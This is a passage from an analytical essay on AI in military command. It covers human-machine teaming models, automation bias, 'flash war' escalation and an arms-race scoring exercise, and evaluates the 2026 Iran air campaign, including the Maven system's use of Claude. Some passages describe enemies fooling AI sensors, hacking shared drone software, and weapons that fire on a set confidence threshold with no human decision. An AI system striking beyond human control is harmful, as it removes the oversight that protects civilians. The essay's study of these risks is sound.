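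Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated systems. Perrow argued that a system whose parts interact in unexpected ways needs people on the spot who can improvise, while a system in which one failure quickly causes the next needs fast central control. He doubted that any organisation could provide both at once, and Johnson worries that AI will make military command more like a system that needs both.

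### Four models of the team

The phrase "human-machine team" doesn't settle who gives the orders. Four models answer that differently:

| Model | What people decide | What the machine decides | When people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Whether to act | What to recommend | At each decision |
| Minotaur | How to carry out their orders | Who does what, and where | After the machine has assigned the task |
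| Meaningful human command | Purpose, acceptable risk and limits | How to achieve the purpose | Before the mission, and again if they change the orders |
| Handler | Whether to use the system, and when to call it back | How to do the task once released | In training, before release and while watching |

*Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015) took the idea from "centaur chess", in which a person uses chess software as an adviser but chooses every move. The name comes from the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. In the most famous centaur chess result, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers in a $20,000 tournament (Breaking Defense, 2015). Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, made this kind of teaming central to Pentagon strategy. Cooper describes the same kind of teaming in the Iran war, with software doing the finding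 and sorting and a person deciding whether to shoot.

Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. But chess is an extreme case of plentiful data and clear goals, because both players see the whole board and the rules define winning. Its history suggests that human-machine teams will not last in the parts of war that most resemble chess. That history is much weaker evidence about campaign planning, where commanders lack information and their governments may disagree about what they want. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* argues for human-machine teams at that level, drawing partly on its author's experience of military planning.

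Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict the reverse arrangement, in which machines direct teams of people. They name it after the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's summary, they expect this because AI is better at the mental work of war than robots are at replacing the human body. Software may be able to plan the search of a town before any robot can climb the stairs and open the doors. In that case, the software would assign each patrol a building, and the soldiers would work out how to get in.

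A team in which the officer directs the machine (a "centaur") can become one in which the machine directs the officer (a "minotaur") without anyone changing the rules. If software chooses which targets an officer sees, in what order and how quickly, it directs the officer's work, even though the officer still approves each strike. A force could prevent some of this by letting officers stop the queue, ask for targets the software left out, or look at the raw images, though these powers would be of little use to an officer with 86 seconds for each target.

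In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that having a human approve each action is the wrong goal for highly autonomous systems. Diplomats and scholars have debated "meaningful human control" of weapons for years, but Hepworth and colleagues say the concept is based on assumptions of simple machines and constant supervision. They would rather adapt mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates. The commander sets out the intent, roles, rules and acceptable level of risk, then monitors progress. They follow Australian doctrine, which treats clear intent as necessary for mission command.

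Mission command also relies on mutual trust, shared understanding and a subordinate's duty to use initiative. On whether machines can meet several of these principles, Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no", depending on the machine's role. A human lieutenant who finds refugees on a bridge knows that the general would want to hear about them before anyone destroys it, even if the orders never mention refugees. Mission command works with machines only if they can recognise such gaps in their orders, or if their limits are tight enough that they have to stop.

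In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood proposes that people treat autonomous systems somewhat as handlers treat working dogs. A handler doesn't know exactly what the dog is thinking, but learns what it does well and which situations confuse it, and takes responsibility for releasing it. Wood intends this approach to make clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. He also separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A system may find enemy vehicles reliably while taking no account of the civilians beside them. Another may deserve more moral trust even though it performs worse, because its designers built in more restraint and it strikes less often.

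Wood accepts that the comparison with animals is imperfect and offers it as a starting point. An important practical difference is that a handler may work with the same dog for years, while a software update can change every copy of a system overnight. The people responsible for the system would then have to relearn how it behaves, perhaps during a war.

### What the view has to show

Human command, including the PLA's "humans plan and AI executes", works only if commanders can give their intent in advance, but the better they do this, the less they are needed later. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgement leads to automation once people can define precisely when each action is right. An order that covered every case would let the machine fight unsupervised, which is roughly what Lacey expects. If an order leaves gaps, either someone must fill them in time or the machine must fill them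 as the commander would have. Language models can interpret a loosely written order better than older software could, but they can also misinterpret it in ways its author did not foresee. So besides writing good orders, commanders need delegation rules that define when a machine must stop and ask, and enough staff to answer it.

Centaurs work only if people keep checking the software's output carefully under pressure. In the earlier example, an officer who caught four of the software's five mistakes let through 1 wrong target in 100. If the same officer, tired and short of time, caught only one of the five, 4 in 100 would get through. Over a thousand targets, that is 40 wrong ones instead of 10, even though a person had the final say on every one. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, software would "in a perfect world"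 free people to spend more time on matters such as compliance with the laws of war. People may instead use the saved time to approve more targets, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could make their reviews even less useful.

A force could test its reviewers by slipping false targets into the queue during exercises, at the pace it expects in war. It would need to count both the false targets they caught and the genuine ones they rejected, since an officer who rejected every target would catch every false one. Cooper's assurance that humans always decide does not show how often reviewers make either kind of error.

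## Two objections to the race for speed: that it is dangerous and that it does not win wars

Lacey expects machines to take over command and Pentagon officials expect people to keep it, but both want forces to decide faster. Some critics of that aim argue that speed itself is dangerous, because forces that react to each other within seconds could turn an error into a war. Others argue that speed helps win wars much less than its advocates suppose, and that armies are giving up good judgement to get it.

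### The fear of a flash war

In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, warned of a "flash war". He was comparing it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped wipe about a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes.

Automated forces could escalate in the same way without any malfunction. Suppose two countries program their systems to answer any attack with 20 per cent more force than they received. If officers take an hour to carry out each response, leaders can telephone each other after the first exchange. If software responds every second, the 25th response comes after 25 seconds and is about 95 times as large as the original attack. Real forces run short of weapons and have to wait for missiles to arrive, so an exchange this fast is most plausible in cyber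 operations and electronic warfare.

Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that war has no equivalent, because nobody can call a timeout. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania considers circuit breakers a promising idea for military AI. But an exchange halts every trader at once, whereas a country can halt only its own systems and may not dare to if the enemy's keep firing.

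In *Hyperwar*, Scharre adds that governments might still choose when to start a war but lose the ability to limit or end it. He considers this unlikely in the near or middle term, so his warning is mainly about what several decades of small steps could lead to.

Scharre also doubts that machines can follow the kind of order that matters most in a crisis. A government can tell its troops to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means on the spot. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new, ground radars had detected nothing, and he could not see why the United States would attack with only five missiles. He thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction. Luisa Rodriguez,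 who interviewed Scharre, suggested that a language model might also understand the stakes and ask why anyone would send only five missiles.

### The competitive trap

A flash war would hurt both sides, but each could still have good reason to build the forces that make it possible. Scharre quotes Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster.

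A simple scoring exercise shows how the trap works. Give a country 3 points for being faster than its rival, and take 3 points from the slower one. Then charge both countries 1 point for every automated force in existence, because each one adds to the risk of an accidental war. Country A's score comes first in each cell:

| | B keeps people in control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in control** | 0 / 0 | −4 / +2 |
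| **A automates** | +2 / −4 | −2 / −2 |

Whatever B does, A scores 2 points more by automating, and the same is true of B. So both automate and each scores −2, although each would have scored 0 if neither had automated.

*Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), by the sociologist of technology Lucy Suchman, examines the work of the US government's commission on AI and national security. The commission warned that AI would shrink decision times "from minutes to seconds" and strain the limits of human thought. But it assumed that an arms race with China was unavoidable and, by Suchman's account, treated every weakness in existing AI as a reason to invest more. Under those assumptions, evidence that the technology is dangerous could never be a reason not to develop it.

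Michael Horowitz gives the best reply to the danger argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which is mainly about nuclear weapons. He points out that militaries want systems that work and leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation, so many frightening scenarios assume that governments will act against their own interests. Speed can also give leaders more time to think. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and software confirms the launch in one minute instead of four, the leader has nine minutes left instead of six.

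Horowitz accepts that a government that fears losing a conventional war within hours might decide to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorise officers in advance to use them. He expects countries to take fewer risks with automation if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, but says there is too little evidence to settle the matter. His reply is also less reassuring for drones and network defences, because an error with them usually does far less harm than a nuclear error, and officers well below the head of government set many of the rules.

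### Human control as a legal and moral duty

Some critics would object to automated forces even if they were perfectly safe. The laws of war place duties on people. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check that the target is military and to call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. Critics also argue on moral grounds that a decision to kill should be made by someone who understands what death means and can answer for the decision.

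*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, says commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes that harm civilians, even when a weapon strikes without an explicit human decision. Accountability after a strike is a weaker requirement than human control before it. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, made a similar promise, which the US Army War College's War Room quotes: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." But a person can be responsible for a shot without having approved it, as a captain is when the ship's automatic gun shoots something down. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers often talk of keeping humans in the loop, but that this is not official policy.

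Supporters of automation can answer that a commander who sets a weapon's limits and releases it is exercising control, as when launching a homing torpedo. This is a good answer when the weapon acts soon after release and in a place the commander knows. But if it acts hours later, among civilians who were not there when the commander released it, nobody has weighed the harm to them.

### Whether current AI can do the work of command

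The second group of critics would abandon the race because they think speed would gain little. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that forecasts of AI commanders are "dangerously wrong" because war and machine learning depend on different kinds of reasoning. Machine learning is inductive, which means it uses many past cases to infer what is likely in the next one. Command requires abduction, which means reasoning from a puzzling fact to its best explanation.

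Suppose a patrol finds an important bridge unguarded. Induction from earlier battles might show that 95 per cent of unguarded bridges were safe to cross. An experienced officer would wonder why a competent enemy had left this one open. The enemy may have run out of fuel, or may want the patrol to cross. Petrov had no earlier nuclear attacks to compare with, and he reasoned in the same way when he concluded that a faulty system explained five reported missiles better than an American attack did.

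Hunter and Bowen conclude that neither more data nor more computing power will fix this, in tactics or in strategy. They also distrust evidence from games. They cite a report that a human player beat a leading Go program in 2023, seven years after AlphaGo's famous win. The player slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones, a danger that a good human opponent would have noticed. Hunter and Bowen also note Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubts about the AlphaDogfight program, which had adapted so closely to complicated threats that a simpler one fooled it.

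Their argument from undecidability, the fact that no program can solve certain problems in every case, is less convincing. They call it the biggest hurdle for AI in war and cite a proof that no program can always work out who will win a game of *Magic: The Gathering*, even when the players have no choices left. But people can't do that either. Commanders rely on good guesses, and a machine could win by making better ones.

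A reply in War on the Rocks says that deep learning can find subtle patterns in millions of wargames and sensor readings, and so detect long-term consequences that people miss. This is still induction on a larger scale, so it doesn't answer Hunter and Bowen. Advocates of speed have a better reply, which is that a commander who recognises the trap at the bridge gains little if the enemy has already crossed somewhere else. They can also reply that language models now suggest explanations as well as probabilities. A model given a report of the empty bridge can list a trap among the possible reasons. Armies can test how often the model's favoured explanation is right against an enemy who is trying to mislead it, and that matters more than whether the model is doing real abduction. The argument from types of logic is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but the practical problem of deception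 remains.

### From a loop to a straight line

Sam White of the US Army War College fears that the armed forces are dismantling the decision model that made them want speed in the first place. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, describes how Boyd's cycle loses its steps:

| Cycle | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe, orient, decide, act | Boyd's original | Officers build a picture from reports |
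| Recognise, decide, act | Software merges the data into one picture | The F-35 fighter projects radar, camera and data-link information onto the pilot's visor |
| Anticipate, decide, act | Software forecasts several possible enemy moves | Analysis of terrain and past movements suggests where the enemy will dig in |
| Predict, act | Software acts on its best forecast | A weapon fires once its confidence passes a set level |

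In the last version, a person sets the confidence level beforehand and has no part in the decision. Boyd wanted to confuse the enemy by acting faster than they could follow, whereas a predict-act system tries to strike before they move. White objects that such a system forecasts what will happen without identifying why, and that going straight from prediction to action leaves no way to correct errors.

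Striking first can also destroy the evidence that would reveal a mistake. If a system destroys a launcher because it predicts the launcher will fire, no missile appears whether or not the prediction was right. A force could count hundreds of such strikes as successes without knowing how many were errors.

White overstates the loss, though. He lists the Phalanx gun as a predict-act weapon. It can't check whether a contact really is an enemy missile, but it does correct its aim as it fires. In a comment on White's article, Bill Ault, like Johnson, worries most about orientation, the step where people discard a picture of the situation that no longer makes sense. He also thinks White uses too little of the work of the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experienced leaders recognise a familiar pattern instead of comparing options. Those leaders also notice what is missing, imagine how a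 plan could fail and work out causes. Software that supplies only the pattern might displace these other skills.

In *Shaping and Adapting*, Tremblay (2015), a US Marine officer, shares Johnson's complaint that people have simplified Boyd's ideas into a case for raw speed. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* adds that Boyd's ideas came from fighter pilots who were not on a network. An enemy who breaks into shared software may turn a whole fleet of drones against its owner, whereas a disloyal soldier can do only local damage. The paper argues for keeping more people in control and retraining them to navigate and communicate without computers, but accepts highly automated systems where speed is critical.

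An article in Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, defends starting from predictions. It proposes a cycle of predicting, acting, looking for indicators and updating the model, arguing that the human brain works this way. By this account, a force that actively searches for its own prediction errors could act sooner and learn more than one that follows the OODA loop. This answers White if the force does look for errors, which takes people and sensors it could otherwise use on the next target.

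White himself expects the change to continue and wants commanders to set limits on it. They should demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis but accept less certainty when survival depends on speed. A system with low confidence should wait or defend by default. He also wants special teams to try to fool the force's own AI, and staff to reconstruct the machine's reasoning by hand in random tests.

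A confidence limit can't prevent every mistake. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time still makes about two mistakes in 200 actions, and an enemy who knows how to fool its sensors can cause many more. In a short story in Military Strategy Magazine, software reports a hostile drone swarm over the Baltics with 98.7 per cent confidence and recommends lethal fire. The officer in charge wants somebody on the ground to look first, because shooting could start a wider war.

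### Judgement that officers do not practise

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that officers develop this ability by making decisions under uncertainty, and that AI takes away the practice. When the network fails or the enemy does something new, an officer who has spent ten years approving a machine's recommendations will have to command without having learned how.

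The most familiar risk is automation bias, in which officers who routinely defer to software stop exercising their own judgement. Another is "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on similar models and so misses the same things. Suppose ten commanders each have a 30 per cent chance of spotting a deception. If they judge independently, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them will spot it. If all ten rely on one model with the same 30 per cent chance, the chance that any of them will spot it stays at 30 per cent. Real commanders share training and doctrine, so the true difference is smaller. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises a related worry, that an army whose commanders all consult AI may believe it has delegated command when it has centralised it inside an imperfect model.

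The last is "delegated infopolitik", Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's name for political choices hidden in the design of software. For example, a program that ranks targets needs a rule for weighing expected civilian deaths. If an engineer sets that rule, a commander may use it for months without realising that anyone made a choice. This matters to them as much as the loss of skill because Clausewitz held that war is an instrument of policy.

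Their evidence is strongest on automation bias, where they cite research on people accepting wrong advice from machines. It doesn't show that officers lose their judgement over a career, which would take years to measure. Advocates of speed can also reply that AI could give officers more practice. RUSI reports that the US military already uses it to generate training scenarios at superhuman speed, so an officer might fight dozens of simulated battles in the time one large exercise takes. This practice would build judgement only if officers had to commit to a decision before seeing the machine's. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers write down their reasoning, challenge recommendations and keep a way of working without computers. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, likewise argues that AI changes how people and machines divide the thinking in a headquarters,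 as well as how fast the headquarters works.

### What restraint would cost

Both objections support slowing down, but they differ on how much a military would lose by doing so. Scharre's competitive trap exists only if the faster side gains a worthwhile advantage, and Hunter and Bowen think that AI has little to offer a commander.

In the scoring example, being faster was worth 3 points and each automated force took 1 point from both countries. If being faster were worth only half a point, A would lose half a point by automating alone. Even if B automated, A would do better to keep people in control, scoring −1.5 instead of −2. Restraint would then need no treaty, because it would be in each country's own interest. At 3 points, however, a country that keeps people in control while the other automates scores −4. Neither will risk that unless it can check on the other, which is harder than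 counting missiles because inspectors can't easily tell whether a piece of software waits for human approval.

Governments act on the advantage they expect, so if Hunter and Bowen are right but armies don't believe them, both sides will automate anyway and risk a flash war for almost no military gain. The advantage also varies with the task, so a country could give up automated campaign planning with little military loss while keeping its automatic guns. Advocates of speed would answer that a small advantage can decide a war between equal opponents, and that the advantage will grow as AI improves.

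The disagreements among all these views come down to five questions:

1. Does faster targeting win wars? Lacey and Husain think it does, while Hunter and Bowen think command depends on something that current AI can't supply.
2. Can forces fight day and night without rest? Husain and Allen stress that software doesn't tire, but a human-machine team still contains people who do.
3. Can a commander give orders in advance to machines? Lacey, White and Hepworth all rely on this, but Scharre doubts that machines will understand orders that leave room for judgement.
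4. Can people check what machines propose at the pace of the fighting? Cooper and Stanley's promises require it, while Brittain-Hale and Soldaat expect officers to defer.
5. Could the fighting escalate before leaders can stop it? Scharre fears that it could, while Horowitz thinks governments have strong reasons to keep control.

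## Does faster targeting win wars? The evidence of the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. American staffs used AI throughout to help choose and strike targets, and they worked faster than in any other recent American air war. The war is therefore the best test so far of the claim that faster targeting wins, but it is an imperfect one, because the Pentagon has published totals but few details and Iran was far weaker than its attackers from the start.

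### From detection to strike order

The main software was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using AI to search drone video. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It draws on official demonstrations, Palantir's documents and interviews in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. These sources are better evidence of what the system can do than of how military staffs used it in the Iran war.

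A target goes through the system roughly like this:

1. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one.
3. An analyst checks the label.
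4. A user selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
5. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. The user watches the result through drones or satellites.

After a strike, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). RUSI adds that AI tools can also help estimate the harm a strike would do to civilians.

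Most of the time saved comes from the first step. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections from one to another by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did the gathering instantly, the whole job would be about 33 times faster, and the part that people do would set the limit, as in the example of the 60-minute headquarters. Cukor was estimating from memory, but a split like this is why the software could help so much without making any decisions.

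Language models came later. Palantir added Anthropic's Claude in late 2024, and it was still in use during the Iran war despite a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that these models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. For example, a computer-vision model might find the same lorry in 40 images, and a language model might detect that it visits one depot every night. Batir said they can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses. Users can question the system in ordinary English, search their own documents, and get help with the slow paperwork of sharing intelligence with allies. In Palantir's 2023 demonstration, an AI assistant proposed courses of action to an analyst, but the scenario was invented and the features were still planned.

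### A record pace, depending on what is counted

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israel struck over 750 more. The American rate then fell, rose again between the seventh and tenth days, and settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Mark Cancian and Chris Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets by the ceasefire, or about 342 a day. CENTCOM's total, reported in Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*, was more than 12,000, or about 316 a day.

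Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), from a British group that monitors civilian harm, collected figures that armed forces had announced in earlier campaigns:

| Campaign | Targets on the first day | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| United States in Iran, 2026 | over 1,000 | 342 over 38 days |
| Israel in Lebanon, 2024 | 1,600 | about 200 over two months |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | not announced | 478 over 23 days |
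| United States in Yemen, 2025 | not announced | 19 over 52 days |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | not announced | about 16 over six months |
| US-led coalition in Iraq, 1991 | 150 | not given |

The first day in Iran therefore covered about seven times as many targets as the first strikes of 1991. The only comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq is looser, because it measures firepower rather than targets. The US military said it had used roughly double the firepower of that war's first 24 hours.

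Armed forces may announce the number of targets, strikes or bombs, and nobody has a standard way to convert one into another. In the first days of the Iran war, Israel announced more than 5,000 bombs and 2,500 strikes, while Airwars estimated that Israel had hit about 2,000 targets. A country could make its campaign look more intense by announcing whichever number is largest.

Israel's opening day in Lebanon was busier than America's in Iran, but Lebanon borders Israel. Weapons have also changed since 1991, when most bombs were unguided and several aircraft might attack one building. A B-2 bomber can now carry 16 large satellite-guided bombs and aim each at a different target. CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but some of that increase is probably due to better bombs.

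### How much of the pace came from AI

Pentagon staff used the software heavily. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent in a month and unclassified use 38 per cent. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, rose about 45-fold, at one point reaching roughly 20 billion.

Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy individual user, such as someone writing code with AI, uses up to a quarter of a million tokens a day. At that rate, 80,000 people would use twenty billion tokens in a day, and CSIS estimates that Maven has about that many users. A much smaller group could use the same number by running automated agents that reread the same files all day. The total doesn't show which of these happened, how much of the output anyone read, or whether any of it led to a strike. It may also leave out most of the image recognition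 that finds targets. Staff also use every system, including email, more during a war.

Writers often quote two figures for how much AI speeds up targeting, and some swap them. CSIS, citing Manson's book, credits computer vision with a tenfold gain and language models with a further fivefold gain. Lacey, in Small Wars Journal, reverses them. If the gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold either way, but Lacey's version doubles the gain credited to language models. Manson's source was an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced computer-vision models for Maven and so had an interest in their success. Neither CSIS nor Lacey explains what the official was timing.

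Some writers go further and say that AI made the pace possible. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, told Fortune three days after the war began that carrying out the strikes in that way would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that CENTCOM used Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. RUSI says only that AI "seemingly" enabled the pace. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss how Maven had performed, and *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), an explainer for the news agency AFP, assumes that Maven played a central role.

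A simple rule helps to test these claims. A force can't strike more targets in a day than the smallest of three numbers:

- the targets its staff have ready
- the targets its aircraft and missiles can reach
- the targets it has weapons to spend on

Suppose a staff can prepare 200 targets a day, the aircraft can strike 400 and there are enough weapons for 600. The force strikes 200. If AI makes the staff ten times faster, they can prepare 2,000, but the force can strike only 400. The pace has doubled, and better software won't increase it further until more aircraft arrive.

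The supply of ready targets probably didn't limit American strikes on the first day over Iran. Cancian and Park say American forces worked from a target list that CENTCOM had long maintained. A staff that added only two targets a day would have 7,300 after ten years, more than half of all the targets America struck. If most of the first thousand targets were already on the list, Claude can't have generated them that day, though it may have ranked them or helped to update them. Lists also go out of date, and officials have blamed old intelligence for a strike on a school in Minab that day.

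The other two numbers were unusually high. The United States had spent January and February building up its largest force in the region since 2003, so the aircraft, ships and missiles were in place when the order came, and staffs had had weeks to match them to targets. Israeli attacks in 2024 and 2025 had already damaged Iran's air defences, and the first week of bombing damaged them further. American aircraft could then fly over much of the country and drop cheap short-range bombs. Cancian and Park say this is why strikes rose after the seventh day.

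AI probably mattered more after that. Cancian and Park think that the original list was running out by about the tenth day, and that new targets were then added more slowly. Somebody had to identify each new target, confirm the identification and plan an attack. Maven is meant to speed up this work, and keeping up a rate of several hundred targets a day for another four weeks may have depended on it. The Israeli magazine +972, which Airwars cites, reported that Israel's air force used to run out of worthwhile targets when it struck 100 to 200 a day, until an AI system called Habsora ("The Gospel") let it keep going for much longer. But Iran has far more military sites than Gaza, so an air force could take longer to run out of targets there even without AI.

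Other American campaigns show that the software doesn't make a war fast by itself. CENTCOM already had Maven, with Claude, when it bombed the Houthis in 2025, but it struck fewer than 20 targets a day. When fighting with Iran resumed in July 2026, American forces hit more than 80 targets on 7 July and about 90 in another round soon afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *Ceasefire collapse* (2026). The government had chosen a smaller operation, limited to reprisals for attacks on ships, and the ability to target faster did not lead it to expand the strikes.

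AI very likely saved the staffs a lot of time, and it may have kept the campaign from slowing in later weeks. The first day is some of the weakest evidence of what AI can do, although most people cite it as proof.

### What held the campaign back

Cancian and Park give several reasons why the pace settled where it did. The list of targets was shrinking, aircraft needed maintenance, and crews needed rest. The best long-range missiles were also scarce and cost around $3.5 million each, compared with less than $100,000 for a short-range guided bomb.

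Estimates in Small Wars Journal (2026) show how far the war reduced American stocks of three important missiles:

| Missile | Stock before the war | Used by the ceasefire | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASSM, which aircraft fire at distant ground targets | 4,400 | over 1,100 | $2.6 million |
| PrSM, which ground launchers fire at distant targets | 90 | 40 to 70 | $1.6 million |
| PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor | 2,330 | 1,060 to 1,430 | $3.9 million |

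These are outside estimates, and others differ. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that American forces used about a third of the JASSM stock, rather than a quarter. Its estimate for the other two is the same, at about half.

CSIS thinks the United States kept enough munitions for any plausible fighting with Iran, and that the danger lies in a later war, especially with China. But depleted stocks reportedly became a major factor in the president's decisions about Iran. American forces fired over 1,000 JASSM cruise missiles in the first month. At that rate, the 3,300 or so that remained would have lasted about 100 days, and forces using software that finds targets faster would have run out sooner. New missiles take four years to arrive.

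Stanley drew a similar lesson in September 2026. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, the war showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. In the public demonstrations, Maven compares the weapons that could hit a target now, but a commander also needs to know which munitions today's choice will leave for later months. The Pentagon is now adding supply and readiness data to Maven, which could help commanders more than another gain in targeting speed would.

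Interceptors were a harder problem because Iran partly determined how many the defenders had to fire. By July, the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 for THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitude, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Park warns that defenders may have to take more risks in choosing which missiles to try to stop, because no other land-based system can readily replace these two.

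This is also where the case for speed is strongest. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, and then launches fell steeply. Israel said it had disabled 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by the sixteenth day. If defenders fire two Patriots at each incoming missile, destroying a missile on the ground saves two interceptors, which together cost nearly $8 million and, according to Small Wars Journal, take about three and a half years to replace. A slower campaign would have left more launchers free to fire in the first week. But Cancian and Park suggest launches may also have fallen because the killing of Iranian leaders disrupted command, or because Iran was saving its missiles.

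It is also hard to tell how much the strikes destroyed. The public count of 13,000 attacks doesn't separate new targets from sites that American forces had to hit again. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said in April that Iran's missile programme had been functionally destroyed. But Lieutenant General James Adams, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, Fox News reported. Maven can turn a damage report into a new target list in minutes, but that only helps if the report is right. A satellite photo can show that a tunnel entrance has collapsed, but not whether the missiles behind it still work.

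### What the strikes achieved

President Trump launched the war to destroy Iran's nuclear weapons programme, end its ability to strike its neighbours, stop its support for allied militias and enable Iranians to topple their leaders. In June he signed an interim deal with none of those aims met, according to the Reuters report *Traffic flows through Hormuz as U.S.-Iran deal takes effect, but questions remain*, published in Japan Today. American officials said the talks that followed could still produce a strong nuclear agreement, but the interim deal collapsed within weeks.

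Trump and Hegseth had already claimed victory in April. The analysts in Military Times' *As US claims victory, Iran emerges bruised but with leverage over Hormuz* (2026) disagreed, because Iran's government had survived and now controlled the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas passes. The attackers had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, about as quickly as anyone can strike an enemy's command, but his son replaced him and the war continued.

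Iran's leaders also claimed to have won, despite heavy losses. Mint's *Why Iran thinks it won the war despite huge military losses* explains that their main goal was to survive, which they pursued by closing the strait and driving up the price of oil. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told the newspaper that Iran had systematically hurt the American economy. To do this, Iran had to frighten shipowners and insurers, which an occasional mine or drone can do, so it did not need to find targets faster than the United States.

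The difference in pace was still visible in December, when both sides were relying on economic pressure that takes months to work. The shipping analysts Kpler counted at least 19 attacks on vessels in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, fewer than one a day. Yet CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December reported that oil cost well over 30 per cent more than before the war. Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. The White House said shipping lanes were open, and Gulf oil exports had partly recovered. An American blockade had turned back or redirected 163 vessels, and Trump argued that it was working well enough to make a deal unnecessary.

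The war is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that the side with the faster decision cycle wins. The United States and Israel could find and strike targets far faster than Iran, but after nine months they had not achieved their aims. This outcome fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that AI could make wars longer and less decisive, though one war can't confirm it.

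The war is much weaker evidence on whether speed helps. Bombing alone may have been unable to topple Iran's government at any pace. If so, a slower campaign would have failed too and probably cost more. The 1991 war, which also began with 38 days of bombing, achieved its main aim with a much lower opening rate, but that aim was to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait. A large ground force did that in four days once the bombing had weakened the defenders. Lacey could also reply that he was writing about the decisive early engagements between advanced forces. The United States won most of its engagements with Iran, and Iran had nothing like Maven.

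### What would settle the question

The Pentagon could find out fairly easily how much of the pace came from AI. For each of the 13,000 targets, it would need to know when the target was added to the list, whether a person or a program proposed it, and how long each step took. The delays would be the most useful to examine, because faster software would have raised the pace if armed aircraft were waiting for staffs to find targets, but would have made little difference if approved targets were waiting for aircraft or missiles.

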